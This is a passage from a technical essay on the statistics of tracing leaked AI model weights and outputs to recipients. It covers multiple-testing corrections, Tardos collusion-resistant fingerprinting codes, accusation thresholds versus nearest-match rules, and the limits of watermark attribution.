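Suppose the developer tries five alignments, each with two selections of layers, and keeps the best of the ten readings. With 1,000 recipients and a threshold of 51 bits, η can be as high as 0.94 percent instead of 0.094 percent. Holding η to one in a thousand then requires 53 agreeing bits, which raises the miss rate for any one reading at 10 percent damage from 0.38 to 2.4 percent. If a report states only that the best reading matched 51 bits among 1,000 recipients, readers can't tell that the developer tried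 ten readings or that η could be this high.

Choosing layers after seeing the results makes the multiple-testing problem worse. There are about 600 million ways to pick 16 layers out of 32, and a developer who searches for the most incriminating selection has in effect tried them all. A Bonferroni correction would be far too strict here, because it would divide α by 600 million even though the selections overlap heavily. The developer can avoid the problem by fixing the layers in advance. Otherwise, the developer can generate new random codewords for imaginary innocent recipients, put them through the same search and see how high their best scores get.

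A developer who queries a model through an API may check every recipient's running score after each batch of replies and stop as soon as one looks high. Each of these checks is another uncounted test. Checking ten times can raise the error rate up to tenfold. With an unlimited supply of independent prompts, an innocent recipient's score will eventually exceed any fixed number of standard deviations, so a developer who continues until somebody matches is certain to find a match, even if every recipient is innocent.

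A developer can avoid this by fixing the number of prompts in advance or by using a test that allows early stopping. In the running example, such a test starts each recipient at a value of 1. If the developer expects a tenth of the source's bits to be wrong, each agreeing bit multiplies the recipient's value by 1.8, because agreement is 1.8 times as likely for the source as for an innocent recipient (0.9 against 0.5). Each disagreeing bit multiplies it by 0.2. The probability that an innocent recipient's value *ever* reaches N/α is at most α/N. With 1,000 recipients and α at one in a thousand, the developer may stop at any moment and accuse a recipient whose value has reached a million. An intact source reaches a million after 24 bits. A source that hasn't reached it before the last bit faces a stricter standard than in the fixed-length test, needing 54 agreeing bits out of 64 instead of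 51.

### A search through six trillion candidates

Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, a November 2026 study of trained weights, shows how an investigator can handle an enormous search. It concerns the chips on which Chinese companies created their models' starting weights. Like a check against many recipients' fingerprints, it looks for the best match among many candidates and so risks finding one by chance, though nobody planted a mark in these models and the study doesn't match them to recipients.

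*What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means* (Owen, 2026) explains that software fills a new model with pseudorandom numbers, which are fully determined by a starting value called the seed. The chip divides the work among many parallel threads, and the number of threads affects where each number ends up. Training overwrites most of the pattern but leaves traces. The investigators try seeds and thread counts until they find the combination that best reproduces those traces, and its thread count points to a type of chip.

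Unemployment Labs searched roughly 6 trillion combinations and estimated that the strongest chance match would reach about 8 sigma, or 8 standard deviations above the average for unrelated numbers. A Bonferroni cut-off at one in a thousand is nearly the same, at 8.2 sigma, if chance scores follow a normal distribution. A single comparison would need 3.1 sigma. The growth is again logarithmic, so six trillion candidates require a score less than three times as high as one candidate does. For the six models that the study links to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the strongest evidence ranged from 49 to 1,385 sigma, and the weakest individual test it reports reached 20 sigma. Chance can't plausibly explain matches that strong. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

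According to Owen, the investigators also tested the winning combination, unchanged, on weights they had kept out of the search. This test makes only one comparison, so it needs no correction for the trillions of rejected candidates. A developer could similarly use half of a codeword to pick a suspect and the other half to test that suspect alone, but this works poorly with 64 bits. The suspect would have to match 26 of the remaining 32 bits to keep the chance of error below one in a thousand. At 10 percent damage, the developer would then miss at least 3.6 percent of sources, compared with 0.38 percent when using all 64 bits and correcting for 1,000 recipients. Holding back data works much better when there are billions of weights to draw on.

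Multiple-testing corrections account only for chance, and even a match too strong to be chance can have more than one explanation. Unemployment Labs found that specially configured AMD chips could produce the same layouts as Nvidia's Blackwell chips. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it checked 377 values for which the two manufacturers' chips give slightly different results. The published weights matched Nvidia's result in 363 cases and AMD's in none. The same test was inconclusive for the other five models, but Unemployment Labs considers AMD very unlikely there because a company would have had to set up a whole cluster in an unusual way.

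## Accusation thresholds in Tardos codes

The thresholds so far assume that one recipient leaked the copy. If several recipients pool their copies, they can deliberately lower their own scores, and a threshold that would have caught any one of them alone may miss them all. Tardos codes are sets of codewords designed to withstand this. They have a proved limit on an innocent recipient's risk of being accused, whatever the colluders do, but the proof requires very long codewords.

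### How colluders defeat coin-toss codewords

Colluders begin by comparing their files. The underlying model is the same, so any difference must come from the marks, and at those positions the colluders can choose what goes into the leaked copy. Where all their files agree, they see no sign of a mark, and most of this research adopts the marking assumption that they leave such positions unchanged. Nuida, Hagiwara and colleagues state the assumption formally in *Optimization of Memory Usage in Tardos's Fingerprinting Codes*: if all the colluders have the same bit at a position, the leaked copy has that bit too.

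Researchers disagree about what colluders can do where their copies differ. Under the strictest assumption, they can only use a symbol that one of them received. Looser assumptions also let them erase the symbol or insert any other symbol. Škorić, Vladimirova and colleagues (2008), in *Tardos fingerprinting is better than we thought*, point out that the distinction disappears for binary codewords, because the developer can read an erased bit as 0 or 1.

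Suppose that three of the 1,000 recipients in the running example collude. They all have the same bit at about a quarter of the 64 positions and leave those alone. Everywhere else, two of them have one bit and the third has the other, and they always put the odd one out into the leaked copy. Each colluder is the odd one out a third of the time, so the chance that a given colluder agrees with the leaked copy at any position is

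$$\frac{1}{4}+\frac{3}{4}\times\frac{1}{3}=\frac{1}{2}.$$

Each colluder has a one-half chance of matching the leaked copy at any position, the same as an innocent recipient. All three colluders therefore score 32 on average, with the same spread as everyone else. Longer codewords wouldn't help, because the colluders would still match in half the positions on average. Any threshold on the number of agreeing bits would accuse each innocent recipient as often as each colluder.

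Two colluders can't hide completely in coin-toss codewords. Wherever their copies differ, the leaked copy has to agree with one of them, so they average 48. The smallest group that can hide completely is three.

Some older codes always identify a colluder and never accuse anyone innocent, but according to Škorić and colleagues they need impractically many different symbols. Binary codes have to accept a small chance of error. Boneh and Shaw published a binary code in 1998, and Tardos's *Optimal probabilistic fingerprint codes* (2003) reduced the required length to roughly the square root of theirs.

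### Building the code

The developer first draws a secret number *p*ᵢ, called the bias, for each position *i*. It is the probability that a recipient gets a 1 at that position. Tardos drew the biases from a distribution proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}},$$

which favours values near 0 and 1. About 41 percent of biases are below 0.1 or above 0.9.

Next the developer draws the codewords, setting each recipient's bit at position *i* to 1 independently with probability *p*ᵢ. At most positions the recipients are therefore likely to have the same bit, so colluders find fewer differences between their copies. Ten colluders whose bits were set by fair coin tosses would all agree at only 0.2 percent of positions, compared with about 35 percent under Tardos's biases.

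When a leaked copy turns up, the developer reads a string of bits *r*ᵢ from it and calculates a score for each recipient *j*, whose own bits are *x*ⱼᵢ:

$$S_j=\sum_{i=1}^{m} r_i\,U(x_{ji},p_i),\qquad U(1,p)=\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}},\qquad U(0,p)=-\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}.$$

Here *m* is the codeword length. In Tardos's original version, the factor *r*ᵢ means that only positions where the leaked copy has a 1 affect the score. At each of these positions, a recipient gains points for having a 1 and loses points for having a 0.

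| Bias *p* | Points for having a 1 | Points for having a 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | +9.95 | −0.10 |
| 0.1 | +3.00 | −0.33 |
| 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 0.9 | +0.33 | −3.00 |

Agreement on a rare symbol counts for more because fewer innocent recipients share it. If one recipient in a hundred has a 1 at some position and the leaked copy has it too, suspicion falls on a small group. If nine in ten have it, a match is weak evidence, but a recipient without it is much less likely to be a source. To stop a single chance match from dominating the score, Tardos excluded biases closer to 0 or 1 than 1/(300*c*), where *c* is the largest number of colluders the code must withstand. For ten colluders, this limits the points from any one position to about 55.

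Finally, the developer accuses every recipient whose score exceeds the threshold, *Z*.

### Why an innocent recipient's score averages zero

At a position with bias *p* where the leaked copy has a 1, an innocent recipient has a 1 with probability *p* and a 0 with probability 1 − *p*. The average number of points is

$$p\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}-(1-p)\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}=\sqrt{p(1-p)}-\sqrt{p(1-p)}=0.$$

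The colluders decide which positions count by choosing where to put 1s in the leaked copy, but they choose without seeing the innocent recipient's codeword, which the developer drew independently of theirs. The innocent recipient's points therefore average zero at every position, however the colluders arrange the copy. The points also have a variance of exactly 1 at each position that counts, so the standard deviation of the whole score is the square root of the number of 1s in the leaked copy, which is at most √*m*.

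The argument doesn't use the marking assumption. If fine-tuning or quantization damages positions that the colluders couldn't see, the true sources may escape, but an innocent recipient's average score stays at zero. The argument does require secrecy. Nuida and colleagues separately assume that colluders know nothing about the codewords actually given to others. Colluders with the developer's private list could frame a particular recipient by copying that recipient's bits wherever their own copies differ.

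The marking assumption matters for catching the colluders. Škorić and colleagues show that the colluders' combined score averages about *m*/π almost regardless of their strategy. Nearly all of it comes from positions where every colluder has a 1, and the marking assumption forces the leaked copy to have a 1 there too. At the other positions, Tardos's choice of biases and points makes the colluders' gains and losses roughly cancel on average. The colluders can shift points among themselves but can barely change the total, so the odd-one-out trick no longer works.

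With *c* colluders, each colluder's score averages about *m*/(π*c*), so doubling *c* halves the average. The standard deviation of innocent recipients' scores grows only with √*m*. To keep the colluders the same number of standard deviations above the innocent recipients, the developer has to make the codeword four times as long.

### Length and threshold

Tardos's length and threshold are

$$m=A\,c^2\left\lceil\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right\rceil,\qquad Z=B\,c\left\lceil\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right\rceil,$$

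with *A* = 100 and *B* = 20. The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number, and ε is the per-comparison false-match rate. According to Škorić and colleagues, Tardos proved the result for *c* of at least 7. Their version of the proof shows where the constants come from. An innocent recipient's chance of exceeding the threshold is less than

$$e^{-Z^2/(4m)},$$

and with *A* = 100 and *B* = 20 the exponent is exactly −⌈ln(1/ε)⌉, so the chance is below ε.

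To keep the chance that a leak is falsely matched to any innocent recipient at or below η, the developer sets ε = η/*N*, which is the Bonferroni correction for *N* recipients. With 1,000 recipients and η = 0.001, ε is one in a million and ln(1/ε) rounds to 14.

| Recipients | Colluders (*c*) | Positions (*m*) | Threshold (*Z*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 140,000 | 2,800 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 210,000 | 4,200 |
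| 1,000 | 20 | 560,000 | 5,600 |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 840,000 | 8,400 |

Making the list of recipients a thousand times longer requires codewords only 50% longer, but doubling the number of colluders quadruples the required length. Codeword length therefore depends far more on the developer's guess about how many recipients might collude than on the total number of recipients.

In the first row, innocent recipients' scores average 0 with a standard deviation of at most 374, and each of ten colluders averages about 4,460. The threshold of 2,800 lies well between the two averages. If twenty recipients collude against this code, they average only about 2,230 each, and many or all of them may escape. An innocent recipient's risk of accusation still stays below one in a million, because that limit doesn't depend on how many recipients actually collude. This protection when the number of colluders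 is underestimated is the scheme's most valuable property for the accused.

### Shorter codes

The 140,000-position code is too long for most purposes. Škorić and colleagues mention that a typical system can reliably extract about seven bits from a minute of video, so the code would need more than 300 hours of video.

Part of the length comes from a very low miss rate that few developers would choose. A miss here means that the developer catches none of the colluders, and Tardos set its probability at ε^(*c*/4). For ten colluders and an ε of one in a million, that is one in a thousand trillion. Škorić and colleagues let the developer choose the miss rate separately from ε. They argue that film distributors can tolerate high miss rates because they can collect evidence from many films over time. Developers of AI models may get only one leak, so they may have less reason to accept a high miss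 rate.

Setting the false-accusation and miss rates separately cuts the code-length constant *A* from 100 to a little over 4π², or 39.5, for large coalitions. For ten colluders, a false-accusation rate ε of one in a million and a miss rate of 25 percent, the numerical result is 45.8. Keeping the rates tied together, as Tardos did, lowers *A* only to about 90, so most of the saving comes from tolerating more misses.

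If the scores are approximated by a normal (Gaussian) distribution, *A* falls to about 2π², or 19.7, for large coalitions. Counting positions where the leaked copy has a 0 as well as those where it has a 1 shortens the code by another factor of four.

| Basis for the length | *A* | Positions for 1,000 recipients and 10 colluders |
|---|---|---|
| Tardos's proof | 100 | 140,000 |
| Proof with separate error rates, 25% misses | 45.8 | 64,000 |
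| Normal approximation | 19.7 | 27,000 |
| Normal approximation, counting 0s as well | 4.9 | 6,800 |

The last two rows use a formula for large coalitions and are rougher than the first two.

Others shortened the code without relying on the normal curve. Blayer and Tassa (2008), in *Improved Versions of Tardos' Fingerprinting Scheme*, cut the length by a factor of about 4 by reworking Tardos's constants, and reduced it further by separating the error rates. Nuida and colleagues replaced the continuous range of biases with a few carefully chosen values, which reduces the length to about 20.6 percent of Tardos's for very large coalitions. For two colluders among 200 users, with a total error probability of at most one in 100 billion, their code needs 6,278 positions, compared with 12,400 under Tardos's formula. For four colluders among 400 users, it needs 19,750 instead of 51,200.

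The best set of biases against two colluders contains only the value one half, so ordinary coin-toss codewords are a sound choice if they have enough positions. They are useless against three colluders who choose the minority bit wherever their copies differ. The developer therefore has to decide what size of coalition to defend against before sending out any copies.

### How far to trust the normal curve

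A score is the sum of many independent contributions, so by the central limit theorem its distribution approaches a normal one as the number of contributions grows. The approximation is most accurate near the average. Under it, a false-match rate of one in a million corresponds to a threshold 4.75 standard deviations above the average, where the true curve can be many times higher or lower than the normal one even though the two look identical on a graph.

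In the running example, the normal curve's error is harmless. It gives a probability about nine times the exact one for a score of 58 or more out of 64, so a developer who relied on it would be too cautious. Rare symbols can instead make the normal curve's estimate too low. In an extreme case, there are 512 positions, each with a bias of 0.01, and the leaked copy has a 1 at every position. According to the normal curve, one innocent recipient in a million should reach a threshold of 4.75 standard deviations. The actual rate is about 80 in a million, because a handful of extra matches at ten points each is enough to reach the threshold. With 1,000 recipients, η would be about 8 percent instead of 0.1 percent.

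Škorić and colleagues argued that real Tardos codes are long enough to avoid this and that the normal curve should stay accurate out to eight standard deviations with as few as four colluders. Simone and Škorić (2011), in *Accusation probabilities in Tardos codes*, considered such arguments imprecise and calculated the probabilities directly. They worked out the distribution of the points from one position, combined *m* copies of it, and expressed the result as the normal curve plus a series of corrections that shrink as the code gets longer.

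For a false-accusation rate of one in 10 billion, the threshold calculated from the normal curve is 6.36 standard deviations. Simone and Škorić found that the threshold has to be 10.4 with a three-symbol alphabet and three colluders who always choose the majority symbol. The normal curve also gave inaccurate thresholds for up to six colluders with ten symbols and up to seven with sixteen. It was accurate for larger coalitions, which need longer codes.

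The normal approximation was safer for binary codes. When each symbol in the leaked copy came from a randomly chosen colluder, the true false-accusation rate was often lower than the normal curve predicts, even for small coalitions. Simone and Škorić subtitled their 2010 preprint "the Gaussian approximation is better than we thought". The approximation therefore seems reasonable for long binary codes, but it is much less safe for short marks with several symbols per position and only a few colluders, a combination that a developer marking model weights could easily end up with.

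### Can colluders cause false accusations?

Colluders who don't know the other codewords can't target a particular innocent recipient, but they can make false accusations more likely. If they lower their own scores, the developer has to lower the threshold to catch them. They can also change the shape of the distribution of innocent recipients' scores.

For Tardos's original binary score, Škorić and colleagues identify the worst colluder strategy as putting a 1 into the leaked copy whenever any colluder has one. Colluders with a 1 at that position gain points, but so does every innocent recipient with a 1 there. The strategy also makes more positions count, which spreads innocent scores out further.

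With three or more symbols, colluders can also reduce their combined average score by choosing, at each position, the available symbol that adds least to it. Simone and Škorić (2011), in *Asymptotically false-positive-maximizing attack on non-binary Tardos codes*, show that for very long codes this strategy leads to the most false accusations. Results for shorter codes were erratic. With three symbols and seven colluders, a small change in how the developer draws the biases can switch the colluders' best choice from the majority symbol to the minority symbol. On one side of this switch, innocent recipients were safer than the normal curve predicts, down to rates below 1 in 10¹⁷, while on the other they were at greater risk than it predicts at rates of about one in 100 million and lower. In the second case, a developer who used the normal curve to aim for a rate of one in 10 billion would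 have set the threshold too low.

No single collusion strategy is the most damaging in every case. *False Positive probabilities in q-ary Tardos codes* (Simone and Škorić, 2012) compares five strategies and finds that the strongest is nearly always either choosing the minority symbol or minimizing the combined score, depending on the settings. For binary codes and very large coalitions, *Collusion-resistant fingerprinting of parallel content channels* (Joudeh and Škorić, 2022) reports that theory suggests the developer's best choice is Tardos's distribution of biases and the colluders' best reply is to copy a random colluder's symbol. A developer who tests a threshold against only one strategy, even the one that is best in theory for very large coalitions, could therefore miss the strategy that does the most damage to a short code.

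### Calculating a threshold for the leak in hand

A developer who has found a leaked copy needs an accusation threshold only for the string of bits in that copy, while the designer of a code has to prepare for every possible leak. Furon and Desoubeaux (2014), in *Tardos codes for real*, call the developer's situation the operational mode. The codewords are already in use and somebody has found a pirated copy, so the length of the code can no longer be changed.

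The developer can find a threshold by simulating imaginary recipients, as when correcting for a search over layers. The developer draws their codewords using the recorded biases and sets the threshold at a score that only a share η/*N* of them exceed. This doesn't require knowing how many recipients colluded or how they did it, or assuming that scores are normally distributed.

A threshold calculated this way can also be much lower than Tardos's. Suppose a leaked copy in the 140,000-position example has 70,000 1s. The standard deviation of innocent scores is then 265, below the maximum of 374. If the scores are close to normal, a threshold of about 1,260 gives an ε of one in a million, whereas Tardos's threshold is 2,800. Colluders who average 2,230 would have a good chance of escaping under the proved threshold but would score well above the simulated one.

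Estimating small probabilities by direct simulation takes many imaginary recipients. To estimate a probability of one in a million to within about 10 percent, the developer needs around 100 million of them, so that about a hundred exceed the threshold. For one in a billion, the developer needs 100 billion. Cérou, Furon and Guyader address this with rare-event analysis, a family of methods for estimating very small probabilities. In one such method, the developer starts with a few thousand imaginary codewords, keeps the half with the highest scores, replaces the others with slightly altered copies of the survivors, and repeats. Each round roughly halves the probability that a random codeword would score as high as the survivors, so about 20 rounds reach one in a million and 30 reach one in a billion.

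Cérou and colleagues stress that a rough estimate of the error rate makes it hard to choose a sensible code length, since the length depends on that rate. A rough estimate is even worse for an accused person, because any error in ε carries over to η.

### Scoring groups instead of individuals

All the scores so far come from simple decoders, which score each recipient separately. A joint decoder scores groups of recipients by how well each group as a whole explains the leaked copy. Laarhoven (2014) notes in *Asymptotics of Fingerprinting and Group Testing* that simple decoders are faster than joint decoders but, unlike them, are not optimal.

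A joint decoder, which tests recipients in groups, can expose the three colluders who hid in coin-toss codewords. Individual agreement counts could never find them, however long the codewords, but wherever all three have the same bit, the leaked copy has it too. The developer can test every group of three for this pattern. Any other group has a 7 in 8 chance of fitting it at each position. There are about 166 million groups of three among 1,000 recipients, so with 64 bits some 32,000 wrong groups would fit by chance. With 194 bits, the expected number falls below 0.001, which is low enough to identify the colluders.

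Among 1,000 recipients there are about 2.6 × 10²³ groups of ten, far too many to score. In *Towards joint decoding of binary Tardos fingerprinting codes*, Meerwald and Furon (2011) therefore score individuals first, discard those who look innocent, and test groups only among the remaining suspects. When they accuse somebody, they use that recipient's codeword to sharpen the others' scores in the next round. A wrong early accusation could distort later scores, so the first accusation needs a strict threshold.

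Group scores also carry a risk for innocent recipients that individual scores don't. Suppose only two recipients colluded, but the developer assumes three and runs the same test. Any group of the two colluders and one other recipient fits perfectly, because whenever all three agree, the two colluders agree. Each of the 998 innocent recipients belongs to such a group. Before accusing a member of a well-fitting group, the developer has to check that the leaked copy is hard to explain without that member.

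### Marks too short for the proof

A developer can draw codewords exactly as Tardos did and still get none of the proved protection, because the marks are too short. Tardos's proof starts at seven colluders, and even then 1,000 recipients need 68,600 positions. The marks of Fernandez and colleagues have 512 bits, and those of Liu and colleagues have 16 symbols. Nasery and colleagues put 24,576 fingerprints into one model. Against ten colluders, that would be enough for the most optimistic figure of 6,800 positions, but not for the 64,000 in the improved proof.

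Suppose a developer uses 512-bit Tardos codewords for 1,000 recipients, with biases between 0.01 and 0.99. The formula that limits an innocent recipient's risk still applies, and for an ε of one in a million it gives a threshold of about 168. But two colluders would score only about 92 each on average, so the developer would usually catch neither. If half the bits in the leaked copy are 1s, the normal approximation gives a threshold of about 76, which both colluders would probably exceed.

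At a threshold of 76, the formula guarantees only that an innocent recipient's risk of accusation is at most about 6 percent, which could mean an average of about 60 false accusations on a list of 1,000. The true risk may well be close to one in a million, but Tardos's proof doesn't establish that. The developer would have to show it by simulating innocent codewords for this leak or by measuring false accusations in experiments, as *BlackCATT* does.

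## Naming the nearest match compared with accusing above a threshold

A developer whose marks are too short for a proven threshold could instead accuse the recipient with the highest score, a rule called nearest match. The developer then doesn't need to know the chance distribution or choose a limit for η, but will always accuse someone, even if no recipient ever held the file.

A margin rule requires the highest score to exceed the second-highest by a set amount. As with a threshold, the developer accuses no one if no recipient meets the requirement.

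### A copy stolen from the developer

Suppose an intruder takes the model from the developer's own servers, before the developer has added any recipient's mark, and posts it online. The developer reads 64 bits from the file. The bits are unrelated to any codeword, so each of the 1,000 recipients in the running example scores 32 on average, but the highest of the 1,000 scores is typically about 45. Under nearest match, the developer always accuses the recipient with the highest score, who is innocent. With a threshold of 51, the developer accuses somebody in 0.094 percent of such thefts.

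A list of recipients is closed if the leaked copy must have come from someone on it, and open if it could have come from elsewhere. Naming the nearest match is a sensible rule for a closed list, because the highest scorer is the most probable source if all recipients were equally likely to be the source before the check and damage flips each bit independently with a probability below one half. The table compares four rules for 1,000 recipients. The middle columns are for the case where the source is on the list and damage has flipped each bit with a probability of 20 percent.

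| Rule | Source named | Innocent recipient named | Innocent recipient named after an off-list leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest match, ties broken by lot | 96% | 4% | 100% |
| Nearest match, nobody named in a tie | 95% | 3% | 67% |
| Lead of at least 7 bits over the runner-up | 50% | Under 0.01% | 0.11% |
| At least 51 agreeing bits | 60% | 0.09% | 0.09% |

Naming the nearest match is appealing because it finds far more sources than the threshold does. But it is the only one of these approaches that depends almost entirely on the list including every possible source to avoid false accusations. When the source is not on the list, abstaining in a tie still leaves a false accusation in two thirds of readings, because those have a single highest scorer.

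When a leak comes from someone off the list, the seven-bit margin protects innocent recipients about as well as the threshold does. But it fails to identify the source more often, because an innocent recipient sometimes scores unusually high by chance and cuts the source's lead below seven bits. A margin also works badly against colluders. Two colluders with coin-toss codewords score an average of 48 each, so neither is likely to be far ahead of the other, and the developer would name nobody.

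A developer can also combine the rules, as in *Watermark-based Attribution of AI-Generated Content*, by naming the highest scorer only if that score reaches the threshold. If the source of the leak is not on the list, the chance of a false accusation is still η. If the source is on the list, the combination spares an innocent recipient who also reaches the threshold but scores lower than the source. Requiring a small margin between the top two scores would make the developer abstain when they are nearly equal.

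Developers can rarely be sure that their list is closed, because staff, contractors and hosting companies may have access to unmarked files. A developer can reduce this problem by marking internal copies too and adding their codewords to the list, so that a file stolen from its servers is traced to the developer. This doesn't help if a recipient removes the mark completely before leaking the file. The reading is then random, and nearest match picks an innocent recipient 999 times out of 1,000 even though the source is on the list.

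### FedTracker and the problem of ties

*FedTracker* (Shao, Yang and colleagues, 2022) uses nearest match to trace leaked weights in federated learning, where a server coordinates training among data owners, called clients. The server adds a different 128-bit fingerprint to each client's copy of the model. To read a fingerprint, the server multiplies certain weights by a secret matrix and takes the sign of each resulting number as one bit.

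Shao and colleagues worry that two clients could tie if the score only counted agreeing signs, so they use the numbers themselves:

$$\text{score}_i=\sum_j \min(\delta,\; b_{ij}f_{ij}).$$

Here *f*ᵢⱼ is bit *j* of client *i*'s fingerprint, written as +1 or −1, and *b*ᵢⱼ is the number read for that bit. If *b*ᵢⱼ has the same sign as *f*ᵢⱼ, it raises the client's score, and a larger magnitude raises it more, up to the cap δ. The server names the client with the highest score, however low that score is.

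In tests with 10 to 50 clients, this score always identified the right client. Counting signs worked equally well in 14 of 16 settings, but it identified only 90 percent of clients in one of the others and 23.3 percent in the other. Shao and colleagues attribute these failures to the information lost in rounding. That may be right, but the 23.3 percent came from a network with 30 clients, and the same kind of network gave 100 percent with 50. Something peculiar to that run may therefore have contributed.

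They also consider ties under the finer score, because tracing would fail if one copy fitted two clients' fingerprints equally well. To prevent ties, they require the clients' fingerprints to have more bits in total than there are weights to hold them, since otherwise a single set of weights could match every client. They also stop embedding a fingerprint once its score is high enough.

A finer score helps when the source is on the list, but it doesn't reduce the risk of a false accusation when the source isn't. Random readings almost never tie under a finer score, so a developer who abstains only in a tie would almost always accuse a client. Every copy in the tracing tests came from a client, so the perfect results don't show what happens when the source isn't one.

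FedTracker checks ownership before tracing. The server trains a common mark into the shared model and traces a suspect model only if it carries that mark. This rules out unrelated models, but the server embeds the common mark before it adds the clients' fingerprints. If somebody stole the model between those two steps, it would pass the ownership check and the server would name an innocent client. Shao and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the server is honest and that the leaker is one of the clients.

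### How crowded the list becomes

As the list of recipients grows, the codeword most similar to the source's gets closer to it. The table shows the median number of agreeing bits for random 64-bit codewords. One column compares a particular recipient's codeword with the most similar one among all the others. The other column compares the two most similar codewords anywhere on the list.

| Recipients | Closest codeword to a given recipient's | Closest pair on the list |
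|---|---|---|
| 100 | 42 | 46 |
| 1,000 | 45 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 47 | 53 |

The same difference appears in the birthday problem. If you are in a room of 23 people, there is about a 6 percent chance that someone else shares your birthday, but a better than even chance that at least two people in the room share one. With 1,000 recipients, a given codeword can resemble any of 999 others, while the whole list contains 499,500 pairs.

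After a leak, the developer needs to know how close the source's nearest rival is likely to be. With 1,000 recipients, that rival typically differs from the source in 19 bits, and damage has to flip at least ten of those bits before the rival scores higher. Before sending out any copies, the developer should check the closest pair of recipients. They differ in only 14 bits, so seven errors among those bits produce a tie. These two are at greater risk than the typical distance suggests, though using 14 bits for everyone would overstate the risk to almost all the other recipients.

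*Watermark-based Attribution of AI-Generated Content* describes choosing each new user's codeword to differ as much as possible from the existing ones, instead of assigning it at random. Finding the best choice is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method is known, so the search starts from a random codeword and flips bits that agree with the closest existing codeword, up to eight times in a row. Users whose codewords would otherwise have been hardest to tell apart were traced more reliably with this method than with random codewords.

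### When a high threshold guarantees the right name

The same study gives a condition under which a leak that passes the threshold must also have the right highest scorer. Let ᾱ be the largest share of bits that the source's codeword has in common with anybody else's. If the reading agrees with the source's codeword in a share *s* of the bits, it can agree with any other codeword in a share of at most 1 − *s* + ᾱ. The source is therefore certain to score highest if

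$$s>\frac{1+\bar\alpha}{2}.$$

If the threshold is above the halfway point between 1 and the largest fraction of bits that any two users' codewords share, a source that reaches the threshold is always the nearest match. With 100,000 users and 64-bit codewords, the closest pair shared 50 bits, which put the halfway point at 0.89, just below the threshold of 0.9. Detection and correct attribution rates for unaltered images were practically identical, and even the user with the lowest rate had more than 94 percent of their images traced correctly. If the 100,000 codewords had been random, the closest pair would typically share about 56 bits, and the threshold would have to be 61 matching bits instead of 58.

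The guarantee covers the worst case, in which all the errors fall on the bits that distinguish the source from its closest rival. In the running example, the closest pair typically shares 50 bits, so the developer would need a threshold of 58. If damage flips 10 percent of bits, that threshold misses 46 percent of sources, while a threshold of 51 misses 0.38 percent. With random damage at that level, a rival sharing 50 bits with the source would match at least as well as the source in only about 2 of 10,000 leaks. For most developers, a lower threshold combined with a small margin would be a better choice.

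The condition also assumes that the source of the leak is on the list of recipients. It rules out confusing the source with another recipient, but if the source is not on the list, the only protection against a false accusation is the low chance that an innocent recipient's fingerprint match reaches the threshold.

### Enough evidence to find a mark but not to name its owner

A developer may be able to prove that a file carries a mark but not which recipient's mark it is. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach, 2024) describes a text-marking scheme with this property. The mark can be detected in short passages, but tracing a user takes longer ones, and the length needed for tracing grows with the logarithm of the number of users.

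Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Forensics for Generative Models*, a paper from July 2026, show that for marks that shift each token's probabilities only slightly, no cleverer method of reading can close the gap. Detection has two possible answers, and the evidence needed to choose between them doesn't depend on how many users there are. Naming one of N users takes about log₂ N bits of information, which is 10 bits for 1,000 users and 20 for a million. Suppose the mark may shift the probabilities of each token by at most Δ, measured in nats (units of information, each worth about 1.44 bits). A text of *n* tokens then reveals at most *n*Δ nats about the user, and any method of naming the user fails with a probability of at least

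$$1-\frac{n\Delta+\ln 2}{\ln N}.$$

When a text is long enough for the mark to be detected but not long enough that this limit no longer applies, an accuser can know that the text is marked and still have to guess whose mark it is. This range of lengths widens in proportion to log N. It exists only in schemes that let someone detect the mark without knowing whose it is, and not all schemes do.

In a simulation with 4,096 users, Li and colleagues detected 99 percent of marked texts at 1,400 tokens but named the right user for only 28 percent. At 2,200 tokens, they named the right user for 55 percent. They also tested a common watermark on GPT-2, a small language model. Detection levelled off at about 28 tokens for any number of users, but the length needed to trace half the texts rose by about 2.3 tokens with each doubling of users, from 16 tokens with 256 users to 61 with 268 million. With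 fewer than around 10,000 users, an accuser could therefore often name the user before detection had become fully reliable.

This is compatible with the finding that a strict threshold makes attribution follow from detection. *Watermark-based Attribution of AI-Generated Content* counts a mark as detected only if the reading closely matches one user's codeword, so detection already requires most of the evidence needed to name the user. Li and colleagues test only whether any mark is present, which requires less evidence.

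### Why the bar is log(N/δ)

Li and colleagues also study schemes in which a user's secret key fixes every token, although the texts look like ordinary model output to anybody without the keys. An innocent user's key would produce a text *X* by coincidence with the same probability, *p*(*X*), with which the unmarked model would write it. Their decoder, the procedure that reads the mark, names a user whose key reproduces the text only if

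$$-\ln p(X)>\ln\frac{N}{\delta}.$$

The text's probability therefore has to be below δ/N, which limits each innocent user's chance of being named to δ/N. This is the Bonferroni correction in another form. With 1,000 users and a δ of one in a thousand, an accusation requires 20 bits of evidence. The threshold of 51 in the running example also meets this requirement.

The threshold compares each user's match with what chance would produce, regardless of how well other users match. It therefore protects innocent users even if the true author isn't on the list, as long as their keys were drawn at random and independently of the text. When simulations skipped the threshold and named any user whose key fitted, false matches occurred at 10 to 10,000 times the intended rate.

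An accuser could instead wait until no other user's key fits the text. For the three language models that Li and colleagues tested, the usual calculation is that this takes about 1.6 times as much text as accusing above a threshold, because ordinary language is predictable enough that innocent users' keys keep fitting for a while. A text can pass the threshold sooner because any particular innocent user can be very unlikely to match it even when a few users on a long list still match by accident.

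Li and colleagues also consider abstaining in a tie, so that the accuser names a user only when exactly one key fits. With a closed list, this rule produces no false accusations, because the true author's key always fits and an innocent user's key can never be the only match. The guarantee fails with an open list, because the true author may not be on it and an innocent user's key may be the only one that fits. It also fails if somebody edits the text, since the author's own key may then no longer fit.

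### What carries over to weights

Both results concern marked outputs, but the reasoning behind the strict-threshold condition applies to any strings of bits, including codewords read from weights.

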